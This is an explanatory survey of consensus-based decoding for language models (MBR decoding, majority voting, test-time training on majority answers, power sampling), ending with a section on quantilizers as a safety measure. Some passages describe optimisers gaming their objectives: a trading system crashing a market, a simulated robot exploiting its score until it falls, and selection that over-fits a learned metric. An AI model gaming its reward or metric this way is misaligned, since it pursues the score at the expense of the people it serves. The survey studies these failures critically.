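A compromise between the samples can be the best answer. If the answer is a number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the average of the samples, even if no sample equals it. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies this idea to answers with a structure that allows such a calculation, and found that the calculated answers beat the best choice from the samples. The calculation still averages over the model's distribution, so it makes up for a lack of good candidates but doesn't correct a mismatch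 between that distribution and the human one.

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, model the disagreement between people explicitly. For peer review, their method chooses the review y that maximises

Σ u(y, ω) · p(ω | x), summing over the possible scores ω for paper x.

The utility measures the quality of the review and how well it fits the score. The distribution now has to match how reviewers spread their scores, which is much easier to check than a distribution over every possible review. A prompted model can still fail to match that spread. For example, Qwen3-14B gave one score nearly all the probability, although reviewers often disagree.

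Daheim and Gurevych therefore also use human scores to build a set of plausible scores. If new papers resemble those used for calibration and each has one correct score, the set contains that score at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. When reviewers legitimately disagree, that 90% guarantee falls to 80%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the set may then be too large to be useful. Choosing the review with the best worst-case utility across the set sometimes favoured generic reviews. Averaging utility over the scores tended to work better.

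## Which biases does consensus decoding correct, and which does it inherit?

MBR decoding can return a bad text even when the model's samples include good ones. The model distribution may favour outputs that people rarely write, or the utility function may give high scores to texts that readers dislike. The search procedure that picks one text can also cause errors, because always picking the highest-scoring text turns a slight preference into a consistent one.

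Researchers can separate these causes by comparing human texts, random samples and chosen outputs for the same inputs. A difference between the random samples and the human texts comes from the model distribution, while a difference that appears only in the chosen outputs comes from the selection. In the second case, trying other metrics with the same model shows how much of the error comes from the utility function.

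### How a majority becomes a certainty

The German word "Schloss" can mean a lock or a castle. Suppose "lock" is the right reading in context, but 60% of a model's translations say "castle", compared with 30% of human translations. Two translations have a utility of 0.8 if they share a reading and 0.2 if they don't.

| Candidate | Average utility against people | Average utility against the model |
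|---|---|---|
| "lock" | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| "castle" | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Ancestral sampling would produce the mistaken "castle" only 60% of the time, but consensus decoding over the full model distribution always chooses it. With 100 pseudo-references, "castle" has a majority in about 97% of draws, and with 1,000 it practically always does, so extra computation makes the mistake more likely.

If the model wrongly wrote "castle" 40% of the time, it would still make this error more often than people do, but MBR decoding would almost always return "lock", doing better than both random sampling and the average human translator. MBR decoding also rejects isolated errors, because they resemble none of the other samples.

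A shared error doesn't always need a majority. Let w be its share of the samples, a the utility between two texts with the error, b the utility between two good texts, and c the utility between a good text and a bad one. The error wins when

w · (a − c) > (1 − w) · (b − c).

If a and b are equal, the error wins only if it makes up more than half of the samples. But if a model sometimes copies the source sentence instead of translating it, those copies are identical, so a is 1. With b = 0.5 and c = 0, the copy wins once it makes up more than a third of the samples.

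### Copies, short translations and common words

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, added untranslated copies to the training data of translation models. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, around 50% of beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of MBR outputs. A model that matched this data perfectly would copy the source about 10% of the time, so most of beam search's copying came from the search itself, which favours the single wording of a copy over good translations that can be worded many ways.

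When copies made up 5% to 25% of the data, MBR decoding beat beam search by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic–German. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that developers can easily filter out such copies, so this result mainly demonstrates the mechanism. They also trained a model on medical text and tested it on four unfamiliar kinds of text. MBR decoding beat beam search on two of them and produced fewer translations unrelated to the source. On familiar text, it generally did no better than beam search.

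The results for length show the effect of the utility function most clearly. These are average lengths in tokens:

| Text | German–French | Azerbaijani–English |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 20.19 | 15.54 |
| Random samples | 19.99 | 15.15 |
| Beam search, no length correction | 19.08 | 13.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.55 | 14.41 |
| MBR with chrF, favouring precision | 18.02 | 12.99 |
| MBR with chrF, favouring recall | 20.89 | 15.88 |

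The chrF metric counts the short character sequences that two texts share. Precision is the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference, and it can stay high when a short candidate leaves out doubtful details. Recall is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the candidate, which favours longer texts. Random samples had nearly the right length, but changing how the metric weights precision against recall moved the average length of the chosen translations by almost three tokens.

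Müller and Sennrich conclude that MBR decoding inherits its length bias from the metric. The metric may not be the only cause, because the outputs were still too short when the researchers balanced precision and recall by scoring each pair of texts in both directions. Short texts may also have an advantage because they avoid details on which the samples disagree.

MBR decoding also overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. Random samples had about the right frequencies. Müller and Sennrich attribute the bias to metrics that reward matching words, since a rare word appears in few of the samples used as references. If 70% of samples contain "big" and 30% contain "vast", MBR picks "big" nearly every time, even though readers would accept either.

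A learned metric can reduce this preference for high-probability wordings. In the English–German experiment by Freitag and colleagues, translations chosen with overlap metrics had average log-probabilities of −11.2 to −13.2, close to beam search at −11.5. Translations chosen with two versions of BLEURT were much less probable, averaging −18.7 and −24.4.

### What human raters preferred

Professional translators then marked the errors in these outputs, giving 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. Beam search averaged 2.03 points per sentence, and MBR decoding with the two versions of BLEURT averaged 1.57 and 1.66. MBR decoding averaged 1.86 with BLEU, but 2.14 with chrF and 2.45 with YiSi, another overlap metric, both worse than beam search. A human translation averaged 0.39. For German–English, the newer BLEURT lowered the average from 0.35 to 0.27, which wasn't a significant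 difference.

The model mattered as much as the metric. When Freitag and colleagues used MBR decoding with their original translation model, the raters' average rose from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6. With a model a quarter of the size, the average fell from 4.31 to 3.55, even though the BLEURT score rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5.

Freitag and colleagues also tried metrics that score each candidate against the source, without pseudo-references. The translations chosen this way averaged 4.05 and 3.44, below beam search, and some had nothing to do with the source. They explain that comparing samples with one another penalises such outliers. This supports the claim that consensus removes isolated errors, although the two metrics date from 2020 and 2021.

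Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, examined what happens when the pool of samples becomes more varied. They drew 1,024 samples per sentence in six ways and chose among them with BLEURT. Two of the settings used epsilon sampling with the same threshold but different temperatures:

| Language pair | BLEURT, temperature 1 | BLEURT, temperature 2 | Human error score, temperature 1 | Human error score, temperature 2 | Human error score, beam search |
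|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 78.6 | 79.6 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| English–Chinese | 67.2 | 68.9 | 3.61 | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| German–English | 76.1 | 76.4 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Chinese–English | 70.2 | 70.1 | 3.02 | 3.38 | 3.61 |

The translators found the fewest errors at a temperature of 1 in every language pair, although that setting had the lowest BLEURT score of the six in three of the four pairs. The 2023 study calls this "reward over-fitting" and suggests that the high temperature exploits weaknesses in the metric. A more varied pool contains more texts that the metric overrates, and choosing the highest-scoring text tends to select one of them. But the temperature changed both the candidates and the pseudo-references, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the over-fitting. All six settings still beat beam search, so here over-fitting reduced the benefit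 of MBR decoding without cancelling it.

### Mistakes that the metric overlooks

Consensus decoding can choose a wrong translation even when most samples are correct, if the metric barely penalizes the mistake. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the learned metric COMET to choose among 100 samples. One German sentence gave 1970 as the year a musician called Green left a band, but the chosen translation gave 1980. They found several such errors where most of the samples had the correct number or name.

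A manual check of MBR outputs found genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers with BLEU as the utility, 4.6% with a version of chrF, and 7.2% and 16.6% with two versions of COMET. Beam search reproduced numbers more accurately than any of the MBR methods.

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich altered single details in human translations and measured how much the average COMET score against the samples fell. The drop was 0.037 for a number, 0.068 for a name, and 0.232 for an ordinary noun. Replacing one human translation with another moved the score up or down by an average of 0.111. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore win if the rest of its wording scores slightly higher.

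COMET also penalised altered numbers much less than altered nouns when the references were human translations, so poor pseudo-references weren't the main cause. Retraining it on about 61,000 examples with deliberately damaged names and numbers helped, but the chosen translations still reproduced numbers less accurately than beam search did.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found a more general failure with a stronger translator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 samples per sentence and had professional raters mark errors in six language pairs. Choosing among them with a single learned metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding. With MetricX, Google's learned metric, the Chinese–English translations were significantly worse than with greedy decoding.

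Scores from other learned metrics didn't reveal the problem. Choosing outputs with MetricX raised the average score on a different metric, XCOMET-XXL, from 82.3 to 85.5 across the test languages. Learned metrics are trained on similar human ratings and can share biases, so evaluating with a second one is a weaker check than it seems.

In an example from Kovacs and colleagues, a seller said that an item hadn't shipped yet and would go out in the afternoon. Consensus decoding selected a fluent translation saying that the item wasn't in stock yet, both with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that fluent errors can win when many pseudo-references contain them, especially if the metric doesn't use the source. But both metrics also gave the wrong translation a better score when they compared it with a human reference, so the fault was in the metrics themselves.

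These results differ from the earlier gains with BLEURT, perhaps because translation models have improved. Raters gave Gemini's greedy translations better scores than they gave the human references, which left less room for improvement. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the earlier gains came mainly from fluency, where current models already do well. Each translation had only one rater, so the comparison for each language is less certain than the overall result.

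Later work treats the problem as unsolved. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), which calls it metric interference, analysed MBR decoding with a 7-billion-parameter translation model and 20 candidates, then reached similar conclusions with a 70-billion-parameter model and 50 candidates. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) applies a matrix technique to the same problem.

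The issue also affects how to interpret studies of larger candidate pools. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew up to 1,024 candidates per sentence. For one translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the rest continued to improve. The MBR experiments used COMET both to choose translations and to score them, and Garcia Gilabert and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to other metrics. Given the high-temperature result, a COMET score that keeps rising is weak evidence that readers would notice an improvement.

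### Does it amplify gender skew?

Always choosing the more common form has more serious consequences when the forms refer to people. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared German–English translations with human references. Random sampling recovered 35% of the references' uses of "she" and 33% of "her". Beam search recovered only 4% and 2%, but recovered more of the male pronouns than sampling did.

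To compare the two methods at the same BLEU score, Roberts and colleagues trained the beam search model on only a third of one pass through the training data. This short training may explain part of the gap, but beam search also favoured the more common gender in fully trained models. It produced more male pronouns in translations into English and more uses of "sie" in translations into German, where the word is common because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

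The two-cluster calculation predicts the same effect for MBR decoding. If 70% of the samples for an ambiguous sentence use a masculine form and the metric scores the two forms differently, MBR should nearly always choose the masculine form. Direct tests of this are hard to find. The closest evidence is in *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 metrics that score a translation against its source without a reference.

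When an English sentence didn't reveal a person's gender, most of these metrics scored the masculine translation higher. The differences were often small. For one of the fairest metrics, the feminine translation's score averaged 99.61% of the masculine one's. But if even a small difference is consistent and the candidates are otherwise alike, a system that always picks the highest score can choose the masculine translation every time.

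Most metrics also did worse on women when the sentence revealed gender. xCOMET XL scored the wrong form higher 1.81 times as often for women as for men. Zaranis and colleagues found that using such metrics to choose translations improved quality but amplified gender bias. Their experiment had no pseudo-references, so it shows that a metric can add to the skew but doesn't measure how much the majority among the samples would add.

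### What mixing models or metrics can repair

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, describe mathematically when errors cancel. For one candidate, let h be the quality score that people would give it, uⱼ its utility against pseudo-reference j, and m the average of the uⱼ. Then

(h − m)² = average of (h − uⱼ)² − average of (m − uⱼ)².

The first average is the *bias* term and the second is the *diversity* term. To derive the equation, write h − uⱼ as (h − m) + (m − uⱼ) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because m is the mean of the uⱼ. In these examples, people would give the candidate a score of 0.7:

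| Utilities against three pseudo-references | Average | Bias | Diversity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.090 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.010 |

In the first row, the errors partly cancel. In the second, every utility is too low, so averaging barely helps. The third row has four times as much diversity as the first but the same error, because bias rose by as much as diversity did. More diversity therefore helps only if it brings the average closer to the human score. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that bias and diversity share a component, which makes it hard to raise diversity without also raising bias.

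Their experiments covered translation, summarisation and image captions. Pseudo-references from ancestral sampling usually had the highest bias, but sometimes gave the best results because they were also more diverse. To estimate bias, the researchers used the metric's scores against human references in place of human ratings, so the experiments can't detect faults in the metric. The squared error also only roughly predicts which candidate is chosen. If a metric underrates every candidate by the same amount, the error is large but the choice doesn't change.

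Kamigaito and colleagues also explain why each extra sample brings a smaller gain. They assume that, once the human choice is known, one sample gives no information about the next, which they consider natural because a system generates its samples independently. But samples from one model share its biases. If the right reading is "lock" and the first sample uses "castle", the next is more likely to use "castle" too.

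Pooling samples from several models helps only with errors that the models don't share, and it can let one confident model outweigh the others. Suppose "Schloss" means "lock" in a given sentence, but three models translate it as "castle" 90%, 40% and 40% of the time. In an equal pool, 57% of the samples are "castle", so "castle" wins even though two of the three models usually get it right. A vote among the models' individual consensus translations would give "lock".

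Freitag and colleagues mixed candidates and pseudo-references from a small and a large translation model. The BLEURT score was 70.5 when both came from the small model and 79.0 when both came from the large one. Taking only the pseudo-references from the large model gave 73.0, and taking only the candidates from it gave 76.2. This is some evidence that better candidates help more than better pseudo-references, but BLEURT was also used to choose the translations, and no human raters evaluated the mixed versions.

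Combining metrics has stronger support from human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues ranked each candidate by several metrics, including learned and word-overlap metrics, and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in those from greedy decoding. In the example with the seller, the false translation scored low on two metrics, and an accurate one had the best average rank.

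Combining near-copies of one metric helps much less. Kamigaito and colleagues trained eight versions of COMET from different random starting points, and using all eight with 64 pseudo-references raised the English–German score only from 85.9 to 86.1. Versions trained on the same data probably miss most of the same errors.

In the table below, "corrected" means consensus removes or reduces an error made by the model or beam search. "Inherited" means the error is already common in the model's samples and consensus keeps or amplifies it. "Added" means the samples are largely free of the error and consensus introduces it.

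| Bias | Main cause | Under consensus decoding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated bad samples | Model distribution | Corrected | Human ratings in Freitag and colleagues |
| Copies of the source | Search, after noisy training | Corrected while copies are a small minority | Müller and Sennrich |
| Text unrelated to the source in unfamiliar domains | Model distribution and search | Corrected in part | Müller and Sennrich |
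| A wrong reading in most samples | Model distribution | Inherited and made nearly certain | Two-cluster calculation |
| More common gender | Model distribution and search | Probably inherited and amplified | Indirect, from Roberts and colleagues and Zaranis and colleagues |
| Outputs too short or too long | Utility function | Added | Müller and Sennrich |
| Too many common words | Utility function and search | Added, but less than by beam search | Müller and Sennrich |
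| Wrong numbers and names | Utility function | Added | Amrhein and Sennrich |
| Fluent but inaccurate wording | Utility function | Added with a single metric, reduced by combining metrics | Kovacs and colleagues |

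## Does agreement among a model's own answers show that they are right?

For an arithmetic problem or a historical date, a reader who checks will accept only the correct answer. A method that averages over a model's outputs therefore requires the correct answer to be more common among them than any other. The model doesn't have to resemble people, who may be wrong.

The best-known method of this type is *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* for problems with a fixed set of answers. The system prompts the model to reason step by step before answering, samples many solutions, and returns the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Bertsch and colleagues point out that, in MBR terms, the utility is an exact match on the final answer.

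Because only the final answer has to match, all the solutions that reach the same answer pool their probability:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r, a | x), summing over all lines of reasoning r.

Suppose the right answer has 45% of the probability, spread evenly over a thousand solutions, while one particular wrong solution has 2%. The wrong solution is over 40 times as probable as any correct one, but the right answer can still win the vote.

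In the original tests, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 74.4% of the GSM8K maths problems with 40 samples per problem, compared with 56.5% with greedy decoding. A model with 20 billion parameters improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems, and PaLM gained only 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA.

Weighting each vote by the probability of its solution lowered PaLM's GSM8K score to 59.9%. As with weighted MBR decoding, this counts probability twice, and it also favours short solutions. Correcting the weights for length brought the score back to 74.1%, because the solutions had nearly equal weights. Wang and colleagues took these similar weights to mean that the model's probabilities didn't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones well.

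### The arithmetic of voting

With enough samples, the most frequent answer is the one the model gives the highest probability. The table shows how often a vote is right on two questions. On the first, the right answer has a probability of 45%, and two wrong answers have 30% and 25%. On the second, the right answer has 35%, a misconception has 40%, and the remaining 25% is spread over many other answers.

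| Samples | Right answer at 45% | Right answer at 35%, misconception at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
| 40 | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 96% | 28% |
| 400 | Over 99.9% | 12% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 3% |

Voting therefore helps on questions where the right answer is already the most probable, and a large enough vote gets all the others wrong. At 40 samples the misconception hasn't yet lowered accuracy much, because its lead is small and the scattered answers no longer win votes.

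A benchmark average can hide these losses. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time on 60 of 100 questions and 35% of the time on the other 40, the misconception questions, a single sample per question gets 41 right on average and a very large vote gets 60. But the vote gets none of the misconception questions right, while single samples get 14 on average. If 70 of the 100 were misconception questions, voting would lower the score from 38 to 30.

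Voting can't lower average accuracy if the answer probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that answers with a probability of 40% are right 40% of the time. Suppose each question in a large set has three answers with calibrated probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Always choosing the top answer is right 40% of the time, while a single random sample is right 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. Voting lowers average accuracy only if the leading answers are right less often than their probabilities imply.

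### Popular myths and unknown facts

A model can learn wrong answers from human text and repeat them often enough to win a majority vote among its sampled answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the web's false claims more thoroughly. A model that imitated the people who took the test would also have scored 94%, so imitating web text was a poor substitute.

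Those models predate current assistants, so the 58% is weak evidence about today's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Its main result, which extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is about base models and holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

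Let V be the set of true texts, E the set of plausible but false ones, and A the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Let δ be the difference between how often training text falls in A and how often the model's samples do. Training pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities of the texts in A would lower the loss.

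Now suppose a fact-checker calls a text true if it lies in A. Half its test items are true texts from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. If its error rate is c, then

share of the model's samples that are false ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

2c is the share of true texts the checker rejects plus the share of falsehoods it accepts. Each accepted falsehood has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of falsehoods it accepts is at most the model's total probability for those falsehoods. The share of true texts it rejects is at most δ more than the model's total probability for everything outside A. That total covers the remaining falsehoods and the true texts outside A, and those true texts have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding the limits on the two shares gives the bound.

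If nothing in the training data separates true statements from false ones, as with a birthday that never appears there, the checker makes many mistakes, and the model must too. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once is an estimate of how often a newly drawn fact will be one the model has never seen.

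A model that perfectly matched error-free data would make no false statements, but learning to do so would take a prohibitive amount of data. A small δ is much easier to achieve, since even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

Disagreement among a model's answers is a useful sign that it hasn't learned a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, two samples will agree only once in 365 tries on average. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model has learned the fact, because a myth repeated often in the training data will also produce agreement.

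Post-training may make disagreement less informative. If it narrows a model's distribution of answers, a model that doesn't know a birthday could give the same wrong date every time. Developers also have an incentive to train models to guess, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

### Asking again, or asking other models

Because samples from one model tend to share its errors, extra votes soon add little. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If any two voters have a correlation of γ, the vote share of n voters is only as stable as that of

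n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. With two possible answers, the error rate of a very large vote is the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Measured correlations within one model can be far higher than 0.1, so high that repeating the question can hardly correct the model's errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) tested models on tasks that included telling true answers from plausible misconceptions. The median estimated correlation between repeated samples from the same model was 1.00, and voting among three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to represent individual voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of the voters.

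*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of voting on questions whose answers are hard to check. Five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters answered each yes-or-no question 25 times. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. No voting rule consistently beat a single sample, even with 125 votes pooled from all five models. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence didn't help either. On the forecasts, every method performed at chance.

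On the expert questions, which came from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably partly because the exam's creators screened out questions that leading models could already answer. The result still shows that a group of models can confidently agree on wrong answers.

Voting may work in mathematics because a problem has many possible wrong answers. If a model has a 45% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the other 55% all goes to the one wrong answer, which wins the vote. On a maths problem, the same 55% can be spread over many wrong answers, so that the right answer wins. Yes-or-no questions are therefore a hard test of voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting. They say that voting works in mathematics because a separate check can filter out wrong answers, but that can't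 explain Wang and colleagues' gains, which came from voting alone.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some overlap above 33% is expected because test writers include tempting wrong options, but shared errors make voting less reliable whatever their cause.

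In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because weaker models had equal votes and one can identify the best model only by checking answers. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

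### Training on the majority answer

Some methods train a model on its own consensus. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took test questions without their answers and sampled 64 solutions to each. They treated the most frequent answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to solutions that reached it and 0 to the rest. They then trained the model to earn more reward, taking new votes as it changed.

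Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. Its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In one experiment with a smaller model, the average score after training was more than 20 points above what voting had achieved before training, so the accuracy of the original majority answers wasn't an upper limit.

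Surprisingly, this worked on AIME even though only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still correct. Wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the majority answer and correctly received no reward.

That figure can be high even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the majority answer to a question is wrong and has 15% of the samples, while the right answer has 5%. The other 80% are wrong answers that correctly receive 0, so 80% of the rewards are correct. But only wrong solutions receive a reward of 1, so training on that question alone would push the model towards the wrong answer. The improvement presumably comes from questions where the majority is right, and from skills that carry over to other questions.

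Part of the improvement may also come from learning to finish answers. On the easiest MATH500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model had done worse on these problems than on harder ones. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of its early failures may have been rambling or unfinished solutions rather than wrong reasoning.

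The gains depend on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the method with Qwen2.5-7B and found a gain of 16.3 points on MATH500 but only 3.0 on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles where the model started at 2.2%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) reports that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority, so the reward undervalues them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a wrong consensus can reinforce itself during training.

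*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires strong agreement before it labels an answer correct. A strict threshold should exclude many answers that lead only by chance when the model's guesses are scattered, but a misconception that appears in nearly every sample would still pass.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use the probability of a whole solution as the signal, without further training. They aim to sample each text y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p is the base model's distribution and α is usually 4.

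Sharpening the distribution over full solutions differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with "A" (40%), which has only one continuation, or "B" (60%), which has three equally likely ones, so that each full solution starting with "B" has a probability of 20%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token and rescales them, so the model starts with "A" 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the full solutions instead raises the share of "A" to 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) ≈ 57%.

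Nobody can list every solution in order to rescale the probabilities, so Karan and Du's algorithm revises a draft. It picks a random position, generates a new ending from there, and accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how likely both versions are. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
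|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On maths, the sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning with correct answers, and on programming it did better. However, sampling at a low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500.

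Sharpening can also make a model worse, because it acts on whole texts while voting acts on final answers. Suppose six correct solutions have a probability of 10% each and two wrong solutions, which share a final answer, have 20% each. A random sample is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over many samples is almost always right. Sharpening with α = 4 lowers the correct solutions' total probability to 16%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines failures of this method and points out that repeated outputs can form a stable but incorrect consensus.

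The sampler may also fail to reach its target. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that algorithms of this type don't converge to the sharpened distribution and act more like a search for probable text. Training models to approximate that distribution more faithfully gave modest gains that varied between models, and choosing the best of several samples did as well or better. Karan and Du's scores show that searching among a base model's solutions can help, but they are poor evidence that the sharpened distribution is more accurate. This fits Zenn and Geiping's finding that making answers more probable didn't reliably make them more correct.

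### Where no single answer is right

Voting on exact wording is useless in open-ended writing because almost no two samples are the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that extending self-consistency to such tasks would require a measure of whether two outputs agree or contradict each other.

Discarding minority answers also does more harm on factual questions than on open-ended tasks. If 60% of a model's birthday messages are funny and 40% are sincere, consensus may discard every sincere message, but most readers would accept the funny one it returns. If 40% of its answers to a factual question repeat a misconception and 35% are right, the vote discards the only acceptable answer. Matching the human distribution more closely helps with the birthday message, but if most people believe the misconception, a perfect match makes the vote select the wrong answer.

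Many requests combine the two situations. An explanation of how to take a medicine can have hundreds of acceptable wordings but only one correct dose. A system could choose the dose by a vote across the model's answers and let the wording vary. Comparing whole explanations by similarity may miss a wrong dose, as it did with the wrong year in the translation about the musician.

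## Can staying close to a model's distribution keep an AI within what people would do?

Voting and similarity scores select among texts that a model would write anyway, but a system that pursues a goal can behave in ways that people hardly ever would. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and causes a crash, because its goal counts only the money. People with the same task rarely cause crashes, so one remedy is to keep the system's behaviour close to theirs, which in practice means close to a model of their behaviour.

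### Choosing at random from the best few

The announcement describes the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts with a trusted base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. When q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary optimiser.

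Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind the safety guarantee. Keeping a fraction q and rescaling it to sum to one multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where D is the base distribution and Q the quantilizer's. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base's.

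Suppose people cause a disaster in one case in a million, and q is 0.01. If the base matches people, the quantilizer causes a disaster in at most one case in 10,000, even if the score ranks every disaster at the top. But if the base is a model that gives disasters a probability of one in 1,000, the bound is one in ten. That model's total variation distance from people could be as small as 0.001, far too small for any of the comparisons of human and model text to detect.

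Taylor also proved that, in the worst case, no other rule does better. A rule with a higher average score must give some action more than 1/q times its base probability, and that action might be the harmful one. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of the work, because it applies when designers know a base is safe but know almost nothing about what could go wrong.

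Carey divides an action's true value into its score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. For the guarantee to hold, he requires that no action be much better than its score indicates. A safe average isn't enough, because if half of the base's actions were 100 points worse than their scores and half were 100 points better, the hidden part would average zero, but a quantilizer might pick only from the worse half.

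Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If a system quantilizes separately each day with q = 0.1, and some harm requires an unusual action on three days in a row, the harm can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. A language model that quantilized every token would multiply hundreds of these factors together per text.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and an ordinary optimiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the optimisers on all three tasks, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task was clearly better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. These small experiments support the claim that quantilizing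 is safer than optimising a bad score, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

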